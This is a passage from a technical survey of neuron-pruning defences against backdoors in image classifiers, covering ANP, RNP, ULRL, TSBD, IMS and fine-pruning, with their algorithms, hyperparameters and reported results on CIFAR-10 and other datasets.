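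The search also has to find the right direction to perturb the neuron. An inactive ReLU neuron has zero gradient, so gradient ascent from the unperturbed network can't use this image to find that direction. A random starting point helps because if δ and ξ are drawn uniformly between −0.4 and 0.4, about 30% of starting points already activate the neuron in the example. A convolutional channel is also evaluated at many positions in many images, some of which may activate it without any perturbation.

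The experiment compares whole networks, but a defender pruning neurons has to judge them individually. Clean networks also fail under large enough perturbations, so some sensitive neurons have nothing to do with a backdoor, as Wu and Wang acknowledge. The explanation is also weaker when the backdoor isn't concentrated in a few distinctive neurons. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) describes an attack that spreads the backdoor over many neurons. Adding noise to those neurons lowered clean accuracy, while ASR stayed high.

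### From sensitivity to a pruning mask

ANP gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. It leaves the weights themselves unchanged and trains only the masks, to minimise

α·L(m ⊙ w, b) + (1 − α)·max over δ, ξ in [−ε, ε]ⁿ of L((m + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

The clean term, L(m ⊙ w, b), is low when the masked network classifies clean images correctly. The perturbed term is low when the network still classifies them correctly under the worst rescaling of its neurons. Wu and Wang set α, which balances the two terms, to 0.2, putting most of the weight on the perturbed term. They never mask the bias, because removing it would harm clean accuracy further. ResNet-18 has only 4,810 neurons, far fewer than its weights, so ANP has few numbers to fit and can work with few clean images.

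The silent neuron from the example shows how the two terms act on a mask. Under the worst perturbation with a budget of 0.4, its output is (m + 0.4) × 1.0 − 0.72, which is 0.68 at m = 1, 0.18 at m = 0.5 and zero at m = 0.32. Images with a stronger weighted input push the mask lower. An input of 1.1 requires m to be about 0.25, and an input of 1.2, the strongest at which the unperturbed neuron stays silent, requires m = 0.2. The clean term stays the same as the mask falls, because the neuron is silent on clean images whatever its mask. For a neuron that the network needs to recognise cats, the clean term rises as the mask falls, which keeps the mask high.

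The algorithm has seven steps:

1. Set all masks to 1.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean images and draw a starting δ₀ and ξ₀ for every neuron, uniformly between −ε and ε.
3. Compute the gradient of the perturbed loss and move every δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut both back to the budget: δ ← max(−ε, min(δ, ε)) and ξ ← max(−ε, min(ξ, ε)).
5. Move the masks a step against the gradient of the whole objective, and cut them back to the range from 0 to 1.
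6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 2,000 rounds.
7. Set masks below 0.2 to 0, which prunes those neurons, and set all other masks to 1.

The inner search takes one step as long as the budget, so every δ and ξ ends on the side of zero that the gradient indicated. On average, half of them end exactly at the limit and the rest between zero and the limit. The step adds one gradient computation per round, whereas adversarial training on images usually needs ten.

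The last step makes the repaired network differ from the one ANP trained. A neuron whose mask ended at 0.6 returns to full strength, so the method works best when the masks end close to 0 or 1.

Batch normalisation cancels a perturbation that scales a channel's weights and bias together. If the search raises both by 40%, the channel's mean and spread also rise by 40%, and the normalisation removes the difference. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the scale and offset that batch normalisation applies afterwards. If u is the normalised activation, γ the scale and β the offset, the perturbed value is (1 + δ)·γ·u + (1 + ξ)·β. The mask multiplies γ, so a pruned channel outputs a constant that depends only on β. *TARE* (2026), which re-implemented ANP, reports that three details of the original code mattered: the mask acts on the scale alone, α weights the clean loss, and the algorithm draws new random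 noise before each perturbation.

### The 2021 results

Wu and Wang trained ResNet-18 networks on 90% of the CIFAR-10 training data. They gave each repair method the same 500 images, 1% of the training data, from the remaining 10%. They averaged five runs and used the same ANP settings against every attack. BadNets and Blend poisoned 5% of the images outside the target class, while SIG and the clean-label attack altered 80% of the images in the target class. They tested both all-to-one and all-to-all versions of the input-aware attack.

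The baselines are fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.01 or 0.02, fine-pruning, and mode connectivity repair, which takes a new network from a path through weight space between two backdoored networks.

| Attack | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning (0.01) | ASR, fine-tuning (0.02) | ASR, fine-pruning | ASR, mode connectivity | ASR, ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 11.70% | 2.95% | 5.34% | 5.70% | 0.45% |
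| Blend | 100% | 47.17% | 10.20% | 65.39% | 13.57% | 0.46% |
| Input-aware, all-to-one | 98.49% | 0.99% | 1.70% | 20.73% | 30.23% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all-to-all | 92.88% | 1.36% | 1.83% | 32.36% | 35.17% | 0.86% |
| Clean-label | 99.94% | 12.51% | 1.17% | 3.40% | 12.77% | 3.98% |
| SIG | 94.26% | 0.40% | 0.39% | 0.32% | 0.52% | 0.28% |
| Average loss of clean accuracy, in points | – | 3.53 | 7.04 | 2.00 | 7.70 | 1.47 |

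ANP brought ASR below 1% for five of the six attacks and lost the least clean accuracy on average. Fine-tuning with the larger learning rate came closest, with an average ASR of about 3%, but it lost almost five times as much accuracy. It was also unreliable against Blend, where its ASR averaged 10.20% over five runs with a standard deviation of 20.64, so it probably failed in one run and worked in the others. Every method brought SIG's ASR below 1%, so that result is only weak evidence for ANP.

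ANP did worse against two attacks than its averages suggest. Against the clean-label attack, fine-tuning with the larger learning rate and fine-pruning both left a lower ASR, although the gap to fine-pruning is not meaningful given ANP's standard deviation of 2.83. Against BadNets, the simplest attack, ANP lowered clean accuracy from 93.73% to 90.20%, its largest loss in six tests, while fine-pruning lost only 1.55 points.

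ANP took 241.5 seconds on average. Fine-tuning took 93.8 seconds, mode connectivity repair 286.1 and fine-pruning 1,427.1.

### What the perturbation contributes

With α = 1, the perturbed term disappears and ANP becomes ordinary pruning, which optimises the masks only for classifying clean images correctly. When Wu and Wang tried this on a network with a BadNets backdoor, ASR stayed high throughout the optimisation and no mask came close to zero. As with the silent neuron, lowering a backdoor neuron's mask may make no difference to the clean loss, so nothing moves the mask away from 1. With the perturbation, ASR fell sharply and a group of masks went to zero.

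Wu and Wang pruned neurons in order of their masks, smallest first, using masks trained with a perturbation (ANP) and without one. In both versions, ASR became low once they had pruned more than 5% of the neurons. Beyond that point, clean accuracy stayed fairly high with ANP but fell markedly without the perturbation. So the backdoor neurons were near the front of both rankings, and the perturbation mainly helped to separate them from neurons needed for the ordinary task.

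Twenty rounds are enough to start this separation. Pruning the 4% of neurons with the smallest masks then lowered the BadNets ASR to 6.28%, with a clean accuracy of 86.65%. But when Wu and Wang pruned more than 10% of the neurons with these masks, ASR rose again. After 100 rounds this no longer happened, and the results were close to those after 2,000 rounds. With 2,000 rounds, they had to prune about one percentage point more neurons to get the same drop in ASR. Wu and Wang suspect that some sensitive neurons unrelated to the backdoor also receive small masks late in the optimisation.

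### Why a stronger search can do worse

One step gives only a rough estimate of the worst perturbation. Wu and Wang tested longer inner searches against the Blend attack and found that the effect depended on the perturbation budget.

| Inner steps | Neurons pruned, ε = 0.1 | ASR, ε = 0.1 | Clean accuracy, ε = 0.1 | Neurons pruned, ε = 0.4 | ASR, ε = 0.4 | Clean accuracy, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
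| 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 93.62% | 233 | 0.46% | 93.44% |
| 2 | 188 | 13.40% | 93.07% | 239 | 1.30% | 94.07% |
| 5 | 235 | 1.06% | 92.95% | 281 | 5.30% | 93.57% |
| 10 | 259 | 0.90% | 92.72% | 296 | 31.34% | 94.28% |

With a perturbation budget of 0.1, a single step was too weak to distinguish the backdoor neurons, and extra steps fixed this. With a budget of 0.4, extra steps made the repair worse, even though ANP pruned 63 more neurons with ten steps than with one. Wu and Wang explain that a large budget makes many neurons sensitive, so a thorough search flags too many neurons and doesn't show which of them belong to the backdoor.

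The objective rewards masks that withstand the perturbation, which may not be the masks that cut the backdoor. When the perturbation budget is small, activating the backdoor neurons is one of the easiest ways to raise the clean loss, so a better search puts more pressure on their masks. When every neuron can change by 40%, the network can fail in many ways, most of which do not involve the backdoor. A thorough search can find these failures, and the masks then adapt to them instead.

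The clean accuracies fit this account. With ten steps at the larger budget, ANP pruned 296 neurons, and accuracy fell only from 94.82% to 94.28%. It must therefore have pruned mostly neurons that the ordinary task didn't need, while leaving some that the backdoor used. However, the differences in accuracy are small and uneven across the rows, and the test covers one attack.

### Budget, threshold and network design

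On the BadNets network with a budget of 0.4, ASR stayed below 4% for α up to 0.6, and clean accuracy stayed at 90% or above for α of at least 0.1. Across BadNets, Blend and the clean-label attack, ASR remained low until α passed 0.5. The budget matters more than α. With α = 0.2, ASR on BadNets was still 7.45% at a budget of 0.2, and very large budgets lowered clean accuracy because the optimisation no longer converged well. Wu and Wang recommend budgets from 0.2 to 0.7.

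A defender cannot measure the ASR of an unknown trigger, so these ranges are useful only if they carry over from one attack to another. Wu and Wang propose that the defender plant a known backdoor, such as BadNets, in a separate network, choose the settings on it, and use them on the suspect network. The three attacks they tested responded to α in similar ways.

The settings do not carry over as easily between network designs. On MobileNet-V2, a small network for devices with little computing power, the optimisation failed to converge with a budget of 0.4, so Wu and Wang lowered it to 0.2. The right number of neurons to prune also differed. ResNet-18 reached a low ASR only after they had pruned 5% of its neurons, while MobileNet-V2 lost much of its clean accuracy beyond 5%. ANP prunes by a threshold on the masks because this transferred better. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave low ASR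 and high clean accuracy on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2. The choice of layer also matters. In a small network for handwritten digits, pruning two convolutional neurons worked better than pruning 150 in a fully connected layer.

Later work has used values further from the originals. Xu and colleagues used budgets of 0.3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet for their own method. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied ANP to the adapter of a model that handles images and text, with a threshold of 0.5 and a budget of 0.012, about 33 times smaller than the budget for ResNet-18.

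Even on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, others have not always reproduced the 2021 results. Xu and colleagues ran ANP with its default settings and report an ASR of 2.13% for BadNets and 0.44% for the input-aware attack, in line with the original figures. WaNet, which Wu and Wang had not tested, kept an ASR of 13.84%. Against Blend, however, ANP left an ASR of 97.24%, compared with 0.46% in the original paper. Both groups used almost the same Blend attack, poisoning 5% of the data and mixing in random noise at a strength of 0.2. Clean accuracy fell only from 94.60% to 94.17%, so ANP may have pruned too few neurons or the wrong ones. Xu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

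*TARE* ran ANP with its original budget, α and number of rounds, but replaced the fixed threshold with a rule that a defender can apply without knowing the trigger. The rule prunes as many neurons as possible while accuracy on the defender's own clean images drops by no more than two percentage points. ANP left an average attack success rate of 51% and cleared the backdoor in only 3 of 14 cases, because it pruned too little. A defender who watches only clean accuracy may therefore stop pruning too early.

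### Using the perturbation without pruning

Xu and colleagues use the perturbation to decide whether a network has a backdoor. Because the perturbation alone gave unstable results, they add a search that splits the features entering the network's final layer into a small group that is enough for correct answers and a remainder that leads to wrong ones. They then perturb the neurons, run clean images through the network, and pass only the remainder to the final layer. If the network has a backdoor, its answers should concentrate on the target class. A four-layer, fully connected network with a BadNets backdoor assigned 3,607 of 5,000 clean images to the target class, compared with 419 for a clean network of the same design.

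They tested this on CIFAR-10 with three network designs and five attacks, training 20 networks for each combination and 20 clean ones for each design. Their method classified 97.2% of the networks correctly and flagged none of the 60 clean ones. Neural Cleanse also flagged no clean networks, but it classified only 60.6% correctly and missed every input-aware backdoor. Both methods used 1% of the training data.

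For the repair, Xu and colleagues keep all the neurons and train the weights to withstand the perturbation. They minimise

L(w, b) + λ·L((1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b)

with λ = 0.5, for 25 passes over clean images equal to 5% of the training data. Average ASR over the five attacks fell from 99.32% to 2.21%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.80% to 92.43%.

The same training without the perturbed term left an average ASR of 38.76%, but the results varied widely by attack. Ordinary fine-tuning left ASR at 87.81% for BadNets and 99.99% for Blend, so the perturbation accounted for nearly all of the reduction in ASR on those attacks. It left ASR at only 1.10% for WaNet and 0.46% for the input-aware attack, which strengthens the suspicion that I-BAU's perturbations contributed little to its success against these two.

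The repair was less complete on a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer. Against the Blend attack, it left an attack success rate of 26.20% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.46% to 79.18%. Ordinary fine-tuning left the backdoor fully working.

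## What other signals pick out the neurons to prune?

ANP prunes the neurons whose rescaling does the most harm, but some of those neurons have nothing to do with a backdoor. Later methods use other signals. Several train a copy of the network to misclassify clean images, then examine which neurons changed or became harmful. Others use the neurons' activations, or test whether a synthesised trigger still works after the neurons needed for clean images are removed. In every case, the defender must also decide how many neurons to remove without being able to measure ASR.

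### Training a network to fail on clean images

Clean unlearning means training the network by gradient ascent on the clean set until its accuracy falls to chance. It removes the network's ability to do its ordinary task, not the backdoor, which is what "unlearning" usually refers to. The defender uses it only as a diagnostic step.

A backdoor makes it easy for gradient ascent to raise the loss. Suppose two neurons in the second-to-last layer each have an input of 1 and a weight of 0.1, so both output 0.1 on a picture of a cat. One is a backdoor neuron that adds 5 times its output to the score for "airplane", the target class, and the other is an ordinary neuron that adds 0.5 times its output to the score for "ship".

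1. Raising each weight by 0.1 doubles both outputs, to 0.2.
2. The score for "airplane" rises by 0.5, and the score for "ship" by only 0.05.
3. If the network gives both classes the same probability, the gradient is ten times as large for the backdoor neuron's weight, so gradient ascent changes that weight ten times as fast.

Airplane images push the weight the other way, but they make up only about a tenth of a clean CIFAR-10 set. An inactive neuron would have no gradient, so this explanation, like the one for ANP, holds only if backdoor neurons are at least slightly active on clean images.

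Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) found in *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* that backdoored networks tend to assign all clean images to the target class after clean unlearning. This fits the explanation and also reveals the target class to the defender.

### Reconstructive Neuron Pruning

Li and colleagues build their repair method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning (RNP), on this step. It has three stages:

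1. Raise the loss on the clean set by changing all the weights, θ, until accuracy on that set is close to guessing (10% on CIFAR-10). Call the resulting weights θ̂.
2. Keep θ̂ fixed, give every channel a mask m between 0 and 1 that starts at 1, and train only the masks to minimise L(f(x; m ⊙ θ̂), y) on the same clean images.
3. Return to the original weights and prune the channels whose masks ended below a threshold.

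The first stage, unlearning, can change each weight separately, while the second, recovery, can only scale down whole channels. If the second stage could also change single weights, it would reverse the first. Li and colleagues tried all four combinations of weight-level and channel-level stages on a BadNets network, and only weight-level unlearning followed by channel-level recovery removed the backdoor's features from both shallow and deep layers.

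They argue that the masks are low because recovery reuses backdoor neurons to make up for the lost clean features. This is hard to follow, because a channel that helps classify clean images should keep a high mask. It seems more likely that the backdoor channels push clean images towards the target class after unlearning, so turning them down is a quick way to restore accuracy. Measuring how much each channel adds to the target class's score would test this.

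The first two stages, unlearning and recovery, are both necessary. On the BadNets network, recovery without unlearning left ASR at 100%. Pruning without recovery reduced ASR to zero but lowered clean accuracy to 40.5%. With both stages, ASR was 0.20% and clean accuracy was 92.22%, down from 93.40%.

The main test used twelve attacks, 500 clean images and a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. RNP lowered the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03%, while ANP lowered it to 14.25%. Much of the difference comes from one attack, feature collision, which makes the internal features of poisoned images resemble those of clean ones. ANP left its ASR at 74.75% and RNP at 1.80%. Without that attack, the averages would be 8.7% for ANP and 5.3% for RNP. RNP did worse than ANP against the input-aware attack, with an ASR of 15.24% compared with 9.20%.

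RNP damages the network more when the attacker has poisoned fewer images. With 500 of 50,000 images poisoned, it left an ASR of 5.29% and a clean accuracy of 84.80%. With 250, ASR was zero but clean accuracy was only 56.32%. Li and colleagues suspect that a weaker backdoor is harder to separate from the ordinary neurons. RNP also works poorly on EfficientNet-B0, a compact network with few spare neurons. In the BadNets test, it cut clean accuracy from 76.74% to 65.62%.

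### Where to stop pruning

Li and colleagues prune as many channels as they can until clean accuracy has dropped by about two percentage points. They also report what happens at different thresholds on the BadNets network:

| Mask threshold | Channels pruned | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 100% | 93.39% |
| 0.6 | 11 | 95.50% | 92.84% |
| 0.65 | 23 | 81% | 92.80% |
| 0.7 | 41 | 0.20% | 92.22% |
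| 0.75 | 75 | 0% | 91.17% |
| 0.8 | 178 | 0% | 86.92% |

Among these thresholds, the two-point rule selects 0.7, which removes the backdoor. A defender who accepted only a one-point loss would have stopped at 0.65, where the ASR is 81%. Clean accuracy at the two thresholds differs by 0.58 points, or about three images in a clean set of 500.

Other groups have had mixed results with RNP. Min, Pham and Sun (2024) ran it on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images and a variant of ResNet-18 in *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples*. RNP reduced average ASR to 6.60%, but it also reduced clean accuracy by 9.61 points. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2025) tested it on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate in *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks*. With ten clean images per class, the median loss of clean accuracy was zero and the median ASR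 was 80.6%. RNP seems to have pruned too much in the first study and too little in the second, although the networks and attacks also differed.

### Ranking neurons by how far their weights move

Min and colleagues apply clean unlearning differently. Their method, ULRL (for "unlearn and relearn"), examines only the final layer, which has one neuron per class. In their ResNet-18 variant for CIFAR-10, that means ten neurons with 512 weights each. The method has four steps:

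1. Raise the loss on the clean set until accuracy on it falls below 20%.
2. Measure how much each final-layer neuron's weights changed. Flag those that deviate from the median by more than 3.5, using the same kind of median-based measure as Neural Cleanse.
3. Restore the original network, then give the flagged neurons new random weights and a bias of zero.
4. Train the whole network on the clean set for 20 passes, minimising

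L + α Σᵢ cos(wᵢ, wᵢ⁰)

where the sum runs over the flagged neurons, wᵢ is a neuron's current weight vector and wᵢ⁰ is its weight vector in the backdoored network. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and −1 when they are opposite, so the penalty pushes the new weights away from the old direction.

In a network with a Blend backdoor aimed at class 0, the neuron for class 0 had a score of 23.20, but the neuron for class 6 also had a score of 12.43. A large weight change therefore does not always identify the target class. Wrongly flagging a neuron may do little harm here, because step 4 retrains it.

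Across twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, with 500 clean images, ULRL lowered average ASR from 98.18% to 1.23% and raised clean accuracy by 0.66 points. The gain comes from networks that had been trained badly. For example, the network with a Blind backdoor (an attack that tampers with the training loss) started at 83.32% clean accuracy and gained 8.93 points. On Tiny ImageNet, the reported average gain is 4.57 points, but the Blind network there started at 2.04%. Without that network, average accuracy falls by about 1.7 points.

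ULRL did less well on VGG19, where it left an average ASR of 12.66% on CIFAR-10 and 36.93% against the ISSBA attack. Min and colleagues report that a higher learning rate removes several of the remaining backdoors, but a defender without the trigger would not know to raise it.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*, tested more directly whether weight changes point to the backdoor. They unlearned the clean task in one copy of a network. In another copy, they used the real trigger to unlearn the backdoor by raising the loss on triggered images. For each neuron k they computed

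NWCₖ = Σᵢ |θ̂ₖᵢ − θₖᵢ|

where θₖᵢ is the neuron's i-th weight before unlearning and θ̂ₖᵢ is the same weight afterwards. In the last convolutional layer of CIFAR-10 networks with four different backdoors, the neurons that changed most in one copy also tended to change most in the other. A defender can therefore estimate which neurons matter for the backdoor using clean images alone.

Their repair, Two-Stage Backdoor Defense (TSBD), ranks the neurons by this score and selects a fixed percentage of the highest-ranked. Some of these neurons also contribute to clean accuracy, so TSBD sets only their most-changed weights to zero in the original network. It then fine-tunes the network on clean images equal to 5% of the training data, minimising L + λ‖∇L‖₂, where the second term penalises large gradients. Lin and colleagues added this penalty because neurons in backdoored networks had larger gradients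 during clean unlearning than those in clean networks, and because ordinary fine-tuning can partly restore the backdoor.

### Do backdoor neurons change most or least?

Li and colleagues' account of clean unlearning seems to contradict this. They conclude that unlearning mainly changes the clean neurons and largely preserves the backdoor neurons, so they reason that a defender who skips the recovery stage should prune the neurons that changed least. Both Min and colleagues and Lin and colleagues would prune the ones that changed most.

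Part of the disagreement comes from what each group measured. Li and colleagues looked at feature maps (a layer's activations, averaged over its channels) and saw that the network still responded strongly to the trigger after unlearning. Lin and colleagues measured both weights and activations, and found that clean unlearning raised the neurons' response to triggered images while barely changing their response to clean ones. A neuron's weights can thus change a great deal while its response to the trigger persists or grows.

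The two rankings still cannot both be right for the same neurons. The weight measurements are more direct evidence, because Lin and colleagues compared them with the effects of unlearning the real trigger. However, their comparison covers the last convolutional layer, while Li and colleagues' main illustration uses feature maps from an earlier one, and backdoor neurons may behave differently at different depths.

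### Training against neuron noise without pruning

To avoid computing second derivatives, TSBD approximates the gradient of its fine-tuning objective by

(1 − α)·∇L(θ) + α·∇L(θ + r·∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖), with α = λ/r

The second gradient is computed after a small step of length r in the direction that raises the loss, so the network learns to classify correctly even when its weights shift that way. BAN, by Xu and colleagues, uses a similar idea, but it rescales whole neurons, as ANP does, instead of moving each weight separately.

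BAN keeps every neuron, so unlike ANP it needs no pruning threshold, but the defender still has to choose the noise size and how long to train.

### Activation statistics

In the tests by Li and colleagues, fine-pruning, which removes neurons with low activity on clean images, left an average ASR of 56.45% across the twelve attacks, probably because many backdoors also use neurons that are active on clean images. Lin and colleagues found that the highest average activation in the last convolutional layer was 0.57 in a clean network and 1.71 in a backdoored one. Neurons in the backdoored network also responded more strongly to triggered images than to clean ones, a difference that a defender without the trigger would miss.

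Batch normalisation may preserve some of this information, because the averages it stores come from training data that includes the poisoned images. Suppose a channel's weighted sum averages 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, and 10% of the training images contain the trigger. The stored mean would be about 0.5, while the defender would measure a mean near 0 on the clean set. A large gap between the two would make the channel suspicious. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the stored mean would be only 0.05, making the signal much weaker. Some methods use no activations. Channel Lipschitz pruning, for example, needs only the weights.

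### Masks learned against synthesised triggers

Dunnett and colleagues combine pruning masks with a search for triggers. Their method, Invertible Masking using Selection (IMS), learns a mask that should remove the backdoor and an inverse mask that should remove the clean task but keep the backdoor. If the network still follows a synthesised trigger under the inverse mask, the trigger probably depends on backdoor channels.

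Each channel has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The number a decides which of the two masks prunes the channel, and s decides whether either may prune it. With the sigmoid function σ, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the two masks are

mask = σ(k(a − 0.5)) + s·σ(k(0.5 − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(0.5 − a)) + s·σ(k(a − 0.5))

Dunnett and colleagues set k to 20, which makes both functions steep around a = 0.5. For example, take a channel with a = 0.2:

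1. The first sigmoid is σ(−6), or about 0.002, and the second is σ(6), or about 0.998.
2. If s = 0, the mask is 0.002 and the inverse mask is 0.998. The mask prunes the channel, and the inverse mask keeps it.
3. If s = 1, both masks are 1, so the channel belongs to a shared backbone that neither mask prunes.

The shared backbone is necessary because without it the two masks would have to split the network into two working halves. In the experiments, the selected channels made up 0.2% to 13% of the total.

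IMS compares two sets of predicted probabilities q and r using an agreement loss A(q, r) = −log(q·r) and a disagreement loss D(q, r) = −log(1 − q·r), where q·r is the sum over all classes of the products of their probabilities. Let f be the backdoored network, f_m the network under the mask and f_inv the network under the inverse mask. The method first trains the masks on clean images so that f_m agrees with f and f_inv disagrees with it. It then alternates between two problems.

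The inner problem searches for a perturbation δ for each clean image x that minimises

D(f(x + δ), f(x)) + A(f(x + δ), f_inv(x + δ))

The first term rewards perturbations that change the backdoored network's answer, and the second rewards those that have the same effect on the inverse-masked network. The inverse mask removes channels needed for clean images, so the search should rely on the backdoor. SAU uses a similar search but compares the backdoored network with a copy that is being repaired.

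The outer problem updates a and s to minimise

A(f_m(x), f(x)) + A(f_m(x + δ), f(x)) + D(f_inv(x + δ), f(x)) + A(f(x + δ), f_inv(x + δ)) + D(f_inv(x), f(x))

plus a penalty of strength λ on s. The first two terms make the masked network give the original answer with and without the perturbation. The others keep the inverse mask useful for the next search. Dunnett and colleagues describe the penalty as a safeguard against pruning too much. As printed, however, it pushes s towards 0, which would make more channels eligible for pruning. Their experiments match the description and not the formula, since a larger λ usually left a higher ASR and a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

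With ten clean images per class, IMS left a median ASR of 4.7% across the 288 combinations, compared with 25.2% for ANP and 6.0% for fine-pruning. Robust accuracy on triggered images was also higher with IMS, at about 71% of the network's original clean accuracy, compared with about 41% for ANP and about 44% for fine-pruning. But IMS lowered clean accuracy by 9.8% of its original value, compared with zero for ANP and 6.2% for fine-pruning. This increase in lost accuracy is larger than the "marginal" one that Dunnett and colleagues describe.

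The synthesised triggers seem to find the backdoor in many cases, since ASR after the repair was usually lower when more of the perturbed images ended up in the target class. But the search can fail badly. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, IMS left an ASR of 90.1% for BadNets with ten clean images per class, and 63.0% even with 100. On a vision transformer, it left an ASR of at least 67% for the input-aware attack in every data setting.

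### Removing channels, scaling them or retraining them

| Method | What happens to the flagged neurons | How the defender sets the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| ANP | Pruned, with no further training | Mask below 0.2 |
| RNP | Pruned, with no further training | The highest threshold that costs about two points of clean accuracy |
| Fine-pruning | Pruned, then the network is fine-tuned | Clean accuracy falls to a chosen limit |
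| ULRL | Given new random weights, then the network is fine-tuned | Weight change deviates from the median by more than 3.5 |
| TSBD | Most-changed weights set to zero, then the network is fine-tuned | Fixed percentages of neurons and weights |
| IMS | Scaled to nearly zero, with no further training | Steep function centred on 0.5 |
| BAN | Kept, and the whole network is fine-tuned under noise | None |

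ANP and RNP round their masks after training, but IMS can leave a channel partly active. For example, a channel with s = 0.5 has a mask of about 0.5 when a is low. In practice, the steep function pushes most masks towards 0 or 1.

Fine-tuning after pruning makes the choice of cut-off less critical, because the network can recover from losing some useful neurons. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned an RNP-pruned network that had been trained with 250 poisoned images, its clean accuracy rose from 56.32% to 77.29%, while ASR rose only from 0% to 0.46%. With 5,000 poisoned images, fine-tuning raised clean accuracy by 0.42 points but increased ASR from 0.20% to 3.78%. Fine-tuning therefore helps most when pruning has damaged the network, and can otherwise slightly weaken the repair.

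A wrong setting may be hard to detect from clean accuracy, as with λ in IMS. On a German traffic-sign network with an input-aware backdoor, raising λ from 10 to 15 increased ASR from 1.1% to 52.1%, while the loss of clean accuracy rose only from 4.7% to 5.6%.

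## Is a backdoor confined to a few neurons?

A defender can prune a backdoor without damaging the network only if the backdoor depends on a small number of neurons that the ordinary task hardly uses. If the network also needs those neurons to recognise cats, for example, pruning them harms cat recognition. Tests with known triggers suggest that many common backdoors in convolutional networks use a few fairly separate neurons, but this varies with the attack, the layer and the type of network.

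### Fine-pruning and silent neurons

*Fine-Pruning* studies three backdoored networks. One recognises faces, and its trigger is a pair of sunglasses. Another recognises spoken digits and outputs the next digit when a recording contains a certain noise. The third detects traffic signs, and a Post-it note makes it misclassify them, though not as any particular sign. In the face network, some neurons in the last convolutional layer responded strongly to triggered images and hardly at all to clean ones.

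The repair relies on this difference:

1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Prune the neurons one at a time, least active first, and measure clean accuracy each time.
3. Stop when clean accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on the clean set.

The first neurons pruned respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, and when they are removed, the attack success rate drops sharply while clean accuracy holds. Pruning then reaches neurons the network needs for clean inputs, so clean accuracy falls and the defender stops.

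In the three networks, ASR dropped sharply only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned. Many of those neurons were idle, so the backdoor occupied a smaller share of the layer than these figures suggest. But a defender who stopped halfway would have seen almost no loss of accuracy and still had a working backdoor. When the loss in accuracy was limited to 4%, pruning alone lowered ASR from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

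The table compares fine-tuning alone with fine-pruning. For traffic signs, ASR is the share of clean accuracy that the trigger destroys. In the last three rows, the attacker trained the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons.

| Network | Backdoor neurons | ASR before | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Mostly separate | 100% | 0% | 0% |
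| Speech | Mostly separate | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Traffic signs | Mostly separate | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces | Shared | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | Shared | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Shared | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-tuning on clean data has trouble changing neurons that are silent on that data, because they receive no gradient. This explains the speech and traffic-sign results in the first three rows but not the face result, where fine-tuning alone removed the backdoor. Probably either the backdoor neurons in that network were not completely silent, or changes elsewhere outweighed them.

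The shared-neuron networks show that a backdoor does not need neurons of its own. Pruning alone failed on them. In the face network, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time ASR dropped. In the speech network, lowering ASR to 13% reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%. A backdoor can also depend on how strongly a neuron fires, since a ReLU output has no upper limit, or it can work by silencing neurons that clean inputs activate. A defender who looks only for neurons that are silent on clean inputs would miss both.

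### The same trigger in different layers

ANP searches for neurons that do harm when rescaled, so it can prune in any layer. Wu and Wang tested it on handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger. One network had 48 convolutional neurons and 512 fully connected ones, and the other had five fully connected layers.

| Network and layers that ANP could prune | Neurons pruned | ASR after | Clean accuracy, before and after |
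|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network, all layers | 8 of 560 | 0.32% | 99.34% → 99.22% |
| Convolutional network, convolutional layers only | 2 of 48 | 0.43% | 99.34% → 99.04% |
| Convolutional network, fully connected layer only | 150 of 512 | 4.42% | 99.34% → 92.48% |
| Fully connected network, all layers | 560 of 2,000 | 1.93% | 98.08% → 93.86% |

The second row is the strongest evidence for localisation, since pruning two channels stopped the backdoor almost completely. In the third row, which covers the same backdoor in the same network, pruning 29% of the fully connected layer left more of the backdoor in place and lowered clean accuracy by almost seven points. So a few channels carried the trigger's signal at one depth, but a later layer seems to have mixed that signal with what the network uses to recognise digits.

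Wu and Wang suggest that the neurons most related to a simple trigger tend to lie in the early layers. The type of layer may also matter. A convolutional filter processes one small area at a time, so it can match a small square closely, while a fully connected neuron in the first layer receives the whole image. ANP had to prune 28% of the neurons in the fully connected network, which is consistent with this idea. But these tests use one simple trigger on the easiest of the standard datasets.

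In larger networks, the share of neurons to prune also differs between architectures such as ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2. Without its perturbation step, ANP does not cleanly separate backdoor neurons from those needed for the ordinary task.

### Measuring each neuron's response to the trigger

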